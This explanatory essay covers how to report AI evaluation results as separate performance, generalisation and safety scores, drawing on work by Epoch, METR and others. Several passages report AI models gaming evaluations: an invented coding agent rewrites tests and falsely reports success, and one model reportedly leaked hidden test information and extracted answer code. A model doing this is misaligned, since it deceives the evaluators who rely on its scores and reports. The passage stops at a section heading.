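# How to report performance, generalisation and safety together in AI evaluation

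## The three scores and who has proposed them

AI evaluation means giving an AI system tasks or situations, recording what it does and reporting the result. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is ready for release, customers to choose between products, and researchers to judge whether a new method improves on an old one. Most results appear as a single number, such as the percentage of test questions that a system got right. Several researchers have argued, for different reasons, that one number is not enough. Their arguments, taken together, lead to three scores. The performance score measures how well a system does a stated set of tasks. The generalisation score measures how widely the system's skill extends to new tasks and how little experience it needs to acquire that skill. The safety score measures how rarely, or how mildly, the system causes stated harms under stated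 conditions.

### One coding agent, three scores

Suppose a company is considering buying a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits the files and runs the tests. The company's engineers give the agent 200 bug reports from old projects, each with tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. (The figures in this example are invented.) Those 200 tasks and the rule for scoring the answers make up a benchmark. The metric is the quantity the rule produces, here the share of bugs fixed. If the agent fixes 144, it scores 72%. The vendor may well advertise the agent's high position on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks.

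The 72% depends on both the language model and its harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or money that apply during the evaluation. A harness that lets the model run the tests ten times before it submits an answer will probably yield a higher score than one that allows a single run, even if the model is the same.

The performance score shows the company that this model in this harness fixes about seven in ten bugs of this sort, but not why. The model's training data may have included very similar projects, or the same ones, and the score would not reveal this. So the engineers give the agent 50 bugs in a programming language that exists only inside the company, with a manual and three worked examples, and it fixes 10. A rival agent, which also scored 72% on the old projects, fixes 30. That gap between 20% and 60% may be the only figure that matters to a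 buyer with unusual code, though a buyer with ordinary code can ignore it. The manual and the three examples are part of the result, since an agent that needed three thousand examples to reach 60% would have generalised much less efficiently.

Neither figure measures what the agent does when it gets stuck. The engineers therefore run it 500 times on bugs that it cannot fix and count the runs in which it rewrites the tests so that they pass and then reports success. This happens 15 times, or 3%. The company could not have worked out the 3% from the other two scores, because an agent's capability does not determine whether it does this. Nor could it have worked out the other two scores from the 3%, because an agent that refuses to open any file would never rewrite a test but would also never fix a bug. The 3% also covers only one harm under one condition, so it does not measure whether the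 agent would delete a live database or write malware at a user's request.

### From one quantity to several

The complaint about performance figures is older than coding agents, and one early version concerned the resources that systems use. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argued that if researchers earn credit only for higher scores, they will pursue them regardless of the resources required or the effect on generality. They listed eight resources: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour (which they call manipulation), computation, network facilities and calendar time.

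Then they looked at what published work had disclosed. For five versions of DeepMind's board-game programs, from the first AlphaGo to AlphaZero, the papers always gave the data used but never the hardware. For 20 systems that learned to play Atari video games, none of the papers covered hardware and only two fully covered software, but nearly all reported performance in full.

How should a reader weigh a higher score against a bigger bill? If the reader's preferences are clear, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in the simplest case subtract one from the other:

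U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

Here ψ is performance, B is the benefit it brings, rₓ is the amount of resource x, and Cₓ is what that amount costs the user. A large company and a lone researcher put very different prices on computing time. When no single set of prices will do, the paper uses the Pareto front, which is the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It compares the board-game programs on three dimensions: playing strength, computation and reliance on human players to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played better than the earliest AlphaGo, needed less computation and used no human games, so the earliest version is not on the front.

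AlphaZero was not on the front either, although people in the field considered it a breakthrough. The authors explain this by its generality, since the earlier programs played Go and AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi. This is a better argument for a generalisation score than anything in the formula, because a careful account of strength, computation and human input still left out what made the system important.

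Generality also saves money later. A system's total cost includes building it and adapting it to each use. Suppose one speech recogniser takes 1,000 hours to build and 1 hour to set up for each customer, and a narrower one takes 100 hours to build and 10 hours per customer. The totals are equal at 100 customers. At 1,000 customers, the general system has taken 2,000 hours and the narrow one 10,100.

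The paper therefore asks organisers of benchmarks to reward savings in resources as well as gains in performance, and asks authors to report the whole range of trade-offs their method allows instead of only its best point. It asks both to count the effort of adapting a method to new problems. It mentions safety only in passing, when it counts losses to outsiders, such as the time callers lose in automated phone menus, and when it remarks that a powerful capability that needs very few resources may be within reach of malicious people. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a companion survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues that shares several authors with this paper, addresses safety directly. It lists questions about a system's design, such as whether an operator can interrupt it or whether it runs for long periods without a reset, but does not combine the answers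 into a score.

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a position paper for a workshop on AI safety in New York, includes a number for risk. Burden and Hernández-Orallo complained that people who worry about "intelligent" machines fail to distinguish three properties that may affect risk in different ways: capability, generality and control.

To separate these, they plot a curve of each agent's chance of success against the difficulty of the task. They adapted the idea from item response theory, a statistical method psychologists use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. One agent in their paper has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. If the testers added a thousand impossible tasks, the average would fall towards zero but the capability would stay at 3.32. This makes the method attractive,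 because the average depends heavily on how many impossible tasks the testers include.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo define generality as how steeply the curve falls. Of two agents with equal capability, the more general one solves nearly everything up to some difficulty and almost nothing beyond it, while the less general one fails some easy tasks and solves a few hard ones. They admit that this definition seems backwards at first and that it does not capture whether a system can work in very different fields.

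Control is the term most likely to mislead. It has nothing to do with whether people can steer or stop the agent. It means that the agent's own behaviour is deliberate and repeatable, and the definition is:

c(π, μ) = Hₘₐₓ − H(μ, π)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ is the environment, H is the entropy of the states the agent visits (roughly, how scattered its movements are) and Hₘₐₓ is the highest possible entropy. An agent that spends equal time in all 16 cells of a grid has an entropy of 4 bits and therefore a control of 0. An agent that spends equal time in only four of those cells has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 2. The agent's overall control is the average of c over only the environments where it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the tester picks.

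The paper also uses the grid as its worked example. An agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal, and some cells are pits it can never leave. The difficulty of a grid is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random reaches the goal. Risk is the chance that the agent falls into a pit, averaged over all the grids. So the paper has four quantities, and risk is the closest to a safety score. For the coding agent, falling into a pit might correspond to deleting a customer database.

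Burden and Hernández-Orallo tentatively expect risk to rise with capability and generality. A more capable agent finds solutions that nobody foresaw, and a more general one needs safety guarantees for more tasks. But an incompetent system is also dangerous because it fails at its job, and an assistant that can handle every easy task offers some reassurance. They claim more firmly that risk falls as control increases, because an agent that scatters its movements less is less likely to stray from the path to the goal and into a pit.

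This argument proves less than it seems to. Control counts only the grids where the agent reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − δ, and an agent that falls into a pit never reaches the goal, so the chance of a fall in those grids is already no more than δ. With δ at 0.1, more control can remove at most ten percentage points of risk there. The grids where the agent usually fails, which may well hold most of the danger, are not counted. For example, an agent that walks the same straight line in every grid, reaching the goal in half of them and falling into a pit in the other half, has high control and a risk of 0.5. The paper reports no experiments and leaves the testing for later. The decision to define harm separately and count it is still sound, because nobody then has to infer harm from how capable or predictable the agent is. Four years later, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024)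 still listed the prediction of dangerous behaviour, alongside performance, among the tasks for future research.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, came at the matter from another direction. They wanted to give a definite meaning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which people usually mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and their framework goes by the name "Levels of AGI". It is a table. The rows are depth of performance, the columns breadth:

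| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Ordinary software, or people doing the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills (a point on which the paper cites the researcher François Chollet). A general system's level depends on its performance on most tasks, so one brilliant result does not raise it. In September 2023 the paper placed the leading language models at Level 1 overall, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things.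 That placement is three years old and no guide to current systems. The paper also asked that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, set out this mixture of levels, and that request still applies.

"Levels of AGI" proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. It also described the harness problem, without using the word "harness". It rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

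Morris and colleagues put risk in a separate table, arranged by autonomy, from a tool that a human fully controls to an agent that acts alone. They reason that capability makes higher autonomy possible without requiring it, and that much of the risk depends on how much autonomy people choose to allow. A model that suggests code when a programmer asks brings a risk of over-trust. If the same model works unsupervised overnight, the concern becomes that it may pursue the wrong goal. A safety score therefore has to state the degree of autonomy to which it applies. The table gives examples of risks at each degree, but Morris and colleagues offer no way to count them.

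Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this division into narrow and general columns because they hold that generality comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replaced it with five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the 2023 levels as a first step and sets out a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities to test systems against. It argues that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of cognition nor compare systems robustly with people.

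### A number or a text, and who owes it

These proposals all lead towards measurement, whereas another tradition expects a paper to explain its model's safety to the reader. One proposal from the alignment research community is that every machine-learning paper should include a section on this. The section would cover three ingredients of danger: misalignment (the system has learned a goal other than the intended one), optimisation (it pursues that goal hard) and influence (it can affect the world). A misaligned system without optimisation resembles a deactivated bomb, and one without influence can do no harm however hard it thinks. The section would also explain what happens if prevention fails, including whether anyone can switch the system off or change its goal after release.

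For the coding agent, this would be quite informative. A coding agent with a company's passwords has a good deal of influence from the first day, which a 3% rate of faked tests does not show, whereas an image classifier has almost none until somebody builds it into a car. But a buyer could not use two such sections to determine which of two agents is safer, and the proposal deliberately leaves out harm by people who misuse a well-behaved system. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has a similar form but concerns the effect of a piece of research rather than the behaviour of a product. It is a questionnaire for researchers about whether their work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities.

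In *The missing column*, the blogger fargento wants companies to report a number. The essay dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, several releases ago. Its evidence is the launch page for Opus 4.7, where Anthropic's main table compared the model with OpenAI's and Google's on coding and tool-use benchmarks. A chart further down the page, on alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend, for example by not lying to them), compared Anthropic's models only with one another. Tests for honesty and scheming existed, but a customer could not use them to choose between companies.

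fargento's remedy is to average the available tests for unwanted behaviour, put the result in the main table with an asterisk, and link to the breakdown in a footnote. The hope is that developers will start asking about the figure, academics will build better versions of it, and companies will compete on it. The essay concedes that flattery, scheming and dishonesty under pressure are different failures that probably do not belong in one average, and asks for the average anyway: "Even a bad first benchmark is useful." Whether companies would simply learn to game it is a serious worry, which fargento accepts as the price of getting the figure into public view.

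The questions behind the figure are about propensity, meaning what a system tends to do unasked. They suit a coding agent very well. For example, they ask whether it will lie about a test passing or invent a function that does not exist. A company that published only this average would leave out whether its safeguards hold when a user deliberately tries to get harmful help, which many readers would expect a safety score to cover.

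| Proposal | Quantities | Form | Who would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Performance and eight resources | One utility figure for a user with clear preferences, otherwise a Pareto front | Authors of papers and organisers of benchmarks |
| Burden and Hernández-Orallo | Capability, generality and control, with risk as a fourth | Numbers | Nobody in particular; a call for further research |
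| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality, with autonomy and risk apart | Levels, with the mixture set out in a model card | Developers of frontier models |
| A safety section in papers | Misalignment, optimisation, influence and the response to failure | Text | Authors of papers |
| fargento | One alignment average beside the usual performance figures | A number with a footnote | Companies |

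No known text first proposed reporting performance, generalisation and safety as three scores side by side. The closest works cover two of the three. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) balances safety and capability on a single leaderboard. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations, lists performance and safety as separate properties that a test may measure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a different trio of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It treats risk as a result of all three being high and does not score it separately.

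The closest working examples come from the narrow field of testing add-on packages ("skills") that developers install in agents. *SkillTester* (2026) reports utility and security separately because, in its words, they "answer different questions". Its utility score gives full credit for a task only where the agent succeeds with the package and fails without it. Its security score is labelled "Pass" at a perfect 100, "Caution" from 80 to just below 100, and "Risky" below 80. *SkillAudit* (2026) reports three scores, for utility, cost and safety, but none for generalisation. Its browser extension links to a report of the results from the page where a developer decides whether to install the package. The utility score is the average gain in pass rate over the same agent without the package, so it shows how much the package helped on the tested tasks but not how much it would help on other kinds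 of task.

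## Why a single leaderboard number misleads

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argue that a single score gives little help in predicting what a system will do in a particular situation, though they concede that anyone can read it at a glance and use it to rank two systems. Several of them also worked on the proposals described above.

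### Where the failures fall

Their main example is a program that classified photographs of faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the results down by group, they found that it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the source of the example, tested three commercial products and reported a worst error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women. All three products did worst on that group, according to the project's page at MIT Media Lab.

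The 90% also depends on whose faces the testers used. Suppose a test contained only darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The same program would score 97.5% if 5% of the photographs showed women, 90% if 27% did, and 82% if half did. Real benchmarks have been unbalanced too. Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% of one government benchmark and 86.2% of one research benchmark that the project examined, so a developer could have done well on either without noticing the fault.

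An average across different tasks has a further problem, which is that somebody has to decide how much each task counts. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, has a leaderboard that averages across them. Burnell and colleagues point out that a simple average gives a task about sports as much influence as one about cause and effect, and that few people who publish such averages explain the choice. (Anyone who wants to combine performance, generalisation and safety into one figure faces the same decision with more at stake.)

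Their most worrying example is an AI system for breast cancer screening that beat six radiologists on the overall figures but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that saw only the overall figures might replace its radiologists, but if it also saw the breakdown, it would probably keep them and use the system as a second reader.

Burnell and colleagues therefore want authors to break results down by features known or suspected to matter, and to publish the result for every test item so that others can try breakdowns the authors did not think of. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. That figure is old, and there have been better examples since, such as the HELM benchmark for language models.

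Breaking a score down also takes labelling work and makes each figure less reliable, because it rests on fewer items. In the invented example of the coding agent, which fixed 144 of 200 bugs, chance alone would typically move the 72% score by about 3 percentage points either way. If the engineers split the bugs into ten kinds with 20 in each, chance would typically move each figure by about 10 points, and one of the ten would probably look like a weakness even if the agent had none. It helps to choose the breakdowns before running the test.

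### The same average from different agents

Two systems can also reach the same average in very different ways. The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, tested agents in a simulated 3D arena on 300 unseen tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent has to reach a reward in the open.

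They labelled each task by the size of the reward, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it, all of which should affect difficulty. They also recorded the reward's colour and whether it was to the left or right, which should not affect it. Then they drew a grid for each agent, with distance on one axis and reward size on the other, and entered the success rate in each cell.

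Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits were predictable. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid. It could often reach a reward on its left but not one on its right, a difference that the overall success rate doesn't show.

Juohmaru may well be the better agent in practice, because its owner could use it only where large rewards are nearby. The paper makes the same point with two imaginary self-driving cars that complete a similar share of their journeys safely. The first has trouble on winding roads in fog, while the second occasionally crashes in any weather. An owner can leave the first car at home on foggy days, but no similar precaution would make the second safe.

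Averaging over the grid's cells instead of over tasks also gives a better summary figure. Like Burden and Hernández-Orallo's measure of capability, this average hardly changes if testers add a thousand tasks that all belong in one cell.

This only works if the testers cover the grid. In the competition, most rewards lay between 20 and 35 units away and none between 5 and 10. Rewards behind the agent also tended to be further away, so the effects of distance and direction are hard to separate. Across all the agents, no single feature predicted success well, and the strongest correlation, for distance, was only −0.20. The analysis is convincing evidence that different agents can have the same average, but weaker evidence that an analyst can predict which features will matter.

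### Which benchmarks a launch page shows

In both of these cases the reader could at least see results from a fixed set of tasks, but a company launching a model also chooses which tests to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common in 16%.

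Two equally good models could each win ten of 20 benchmarks through luck and small differences in emphasis. If each company publishes only the ten its model won, both can truthfully show a table in which their own model leads every row.

Companies also label the same benchmark differently. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing results on unrelated tests.

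These counts do not show that anybody hid a bad result. The sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, and a speech benchmark does not apply to a text-only model. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, which may contain further results. Still, their figures show that readers can compare little between models from launch pages alone.

Companies have strong reasons to care about these figures. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. They reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks, where recurring complaints included misaligned incentives and gaming. Because they deliberately collected critical papers, their review shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

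### Points without a unit

Even an honest and complete set of scores is hard to read as a measure of progress. A score of 60% means that a model correctly answered 60% of the questions the benchmark's makers happened to write. With a different mix of questions, the same improvement in ability could have raised the score by more or less. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on this problem, considers a test of 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the score will respond sharply to differences in ability near that level and barely at all elsewhere. If they range from easy to very hard, the score will respond over a wide range of ability, but it will be noisier because there are few questions at each level.

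Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, show how large the effect can be. Epoch publishes an index of model ability, explained below, on which GPT-5 stands at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On average the two are equally hard for models, but scores on ARC-AGI climb much more steeply. The columns for 130 and 160 in this table apply the same formula to Epoch's figures:

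| Ability on Epoch's index | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score on WeirdML | 23% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 4% | 25% | 72% | 95% |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. If the best model gained exactly 10 index points every year, its ARC-AGI score would rise by 21 percentage points, then 47, then 23. Someone who plotted that score might well write that progress sped up and then stalled, even though ability rose by the same amount each year.

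The index only partly supplies the missing unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* page calls absolute values on the index meaningless by themselves. Epoch intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other quantities need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

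According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024, which is a straight line on a chart of the index. If the relationship between the index and METR's measure has held, the same progress charted in hours is a curve that doubles roughly every four months. "Steady progress" and "explosive progress" would both be fair headlines for the same models. Hours do have the advantage that people who have never seen the benchmark can understand them.

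### The case for one number

There is still a good case for a single capability figure, because individual benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Bad and terrible models both score 0%, good and excellent ones both score close to 100%, and models move quickly from one end to the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by placing around 200 models and 40 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch maintains an up-to-date version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

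The difficulty in building such a scale is circular. To judge a model from its score, one has to know how hard the test was, and to judge the test, one has to know how able the models were that took it. Epoch estimates both together, using a version of the item response theory that Burden and Hernández-Orallo borrowed from. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

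An invented example shows how this allows comparison between models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, X and Y. Model A takes only X and scores 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of X. Model B scores 80% on X, so its capability is about 14 points above A's. B also scores 20% on Y, so Y's difficulty is about 14 points above B's capability. Model C takes only Y and scores 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of Y, which is about 28 points above A's capability.

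In the real calculation, the slopes are also unknown, and the hundreds of scores are not consistent with one another. Epoch looks for the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the data reasonably well, and publishes each model's mean capability with a 90% interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

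This partly solves the problem with launch pages, since two models can be compared through other models even if their makers chose different tests. Epoch also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective publication. Epoch acknowledges that a company can still train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, giving it a higher index score than its abilities justify.

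The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues call this assumption over-simplified, but the data suggest that it is still useful. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark results that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains, and so on.

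The first sum accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that did well on science questions generally also did well on coding and mathematics. To test whether the other sums meant anything, Epoch compared them with random data of the same shape. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

Many models had not taken many of the tests, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar entries. This may have made the scores look more orderly than they would in a complete table.

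Models score higher on the second sum if they are good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The effect is small, but it fits what Anthropic was known to be working on.

One dimension may explain so much because there is a single underlying ability, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Or there may be many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a buyer with an unusual task could infer little from a high index about how a model would do on work that no developer has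 trained for. This possibility alone would justify measuring generalisation separately.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is a more recent attempt to use several dimensions, with mixed results. It added groups of humans to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can reproduce how people and models rank on both tests.

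The lab predicted left-out scores much better with four scales (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) than with one. Some of that gain probably comes from including human test-takers, whom Epoch's index does not cover. The lab also had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs found different sets of scales unless it added assumptions about which test-takers ought to be better. So one number is clearly inadequate for comparing models with people, but nobody yet knows which four numbers should replace it.

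A single capability figure is defensible for ranking models if it is reported with its interval and date. Epoch's table puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but each interval is about 6 points wide, so their order is uncertain. The estimates also change as new results arrive. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 is at 150.0 in that table but at 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

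### Why safety does not fit on the same scale

An index can only summarise the scores that go into it. The benchmarks behind the ECI involve answering questions, writing code, proving theorems or operating software, and a higher score always means the model did more of the task. None of the benchmarks that Epoch lists with the largest weights measures how often a model rewrites a failing test or helps someone write malware.

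Adding such tests to the index would not help much. Epoch's formula allows only positive slopes, so a more capable model's expected score must be higher on every benchmark. Suppose more capable coding agents rewrote tests more often, so that their honesty scores fell as their capability rose. The formula cannot describe a falling curve. The closest fit would be to treat the honesty test as nearly flat and very noisy, which would give it almost no influence on any model's index.

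If honesty instead rose in step with capability, the test would fit the index but add little information to it. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that some existing safety benchmarks behave this way. If honesty were unrelated to capability, one agent with an index of 155 might rewrite tests in 3% of runs and another with the same index in 30%. A principal component analysis with enough data would put that difference on its own dimension, which amounts to reporting it separately.

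Epoch AI does publish narrower indices. Its *Domain-specific ECI* page explains that Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general calculation and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as mathematics. The cybersecurity index also draws on benchmarks from outside the general index. A high value means that a model is good at security tasks, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. The index doesn't measure whether the model would help an attacker who asked, so it isn't a safety score, though it may look like one.

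## How to report performance

A reader can use the coding agent's 72% only if they know enough to repeat the test, or at least to see why a repeat might come out differently. That takes about half a page. An entry for the invented agent might look like this, in roughly the order in which the testers would do the work:

| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version and date; harness version; file editor and test runner but no internet; at most 10 test runs and $5 per bug |
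| Scoring rule | One attempt per bug; a fix counts if every test passes and the agent has not edited the tests |
| Checks on the items | Two engineers worked through all 200 bugs beforehand and replaced 6 that had faulty tests |
| Result | 135 of 200, or 67.5% (95% interval 61% to 74%) |
| Cheating | 9 more runs passed only because the agent edited the tests; scored as failures |
| Cost | $400 in total, or $2.96 per bug fixed |
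| Elicitation | Three harness settings tried on 30 other bugs, and the best one kept |
| Task-level results | A file with the outcome, cost and log of every run |

The nine runs with edited tests explain why the headline figure is now 67.5%.

### The system and its budget

A model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers ran. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one. The harness, the software used to run the evaluation, can matter as much as the version. In its January update, METR (2026) compared five models on the same tasks in two harnesses, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect.

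The intervals around these figures overlap heavily, so much of the difference may be noise. But when METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because of its prompts and tools. Gaps between harnesses can be much larger. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 62.7% in another.

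If a report leaves out the harness, readers will credit the model with whatever the surrounding software contributed. If it leaves out the budget, they can't tell whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because the agent reached its spending limit.

### The scoring rule and the bar for success

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a certain bug each time it tries. In five independent tries, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once and a 1% chance of succeeding every time. A vendor could truthfully publish any of these three figures, so the report has to state how many tries the agent had and how many had to succeed.

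METR's time horizon also depends on where one sets the bar. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve can take this form:

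p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. A manager who knew only that the 50% horizon was almost five hours might hand over three-hour tasks without review, and more than two in five would fail.

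METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

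The benchmark version also belongs in the report. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes when METR enlarged its suite in January, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October, gives about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. By then the 80% figure had nearly doubled, although the model had not changed.

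One reason may be that difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. In that range, a slight improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its horizon. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

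### When the system cheats

A scoring rule also has to cover systems that get the right output by a forbidden route. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In METR's usual harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

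| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

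Each of these rules can bias the estimate of a model's ability. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to do the task as asked. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

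A performance score can therefore depend on how testers judge a model's conduct. Two equally able models could get very different scores because one cheats more, or because their testers treat cheating differently. The choice matters little for the coding agent, which scores 67.5% if the nine runs count as failures, 70.7% if the engineers discard them and 72% if they count as successes. A report can still give the number of such runs and the score under each rule in a single line.

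The report should also describe how the testers looked for cheating, because unnoticed cheating counts as success under any scoring rule. METR searches its logs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then review the suspicious runs. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, which is another reason to publish them.

### Faulty test items

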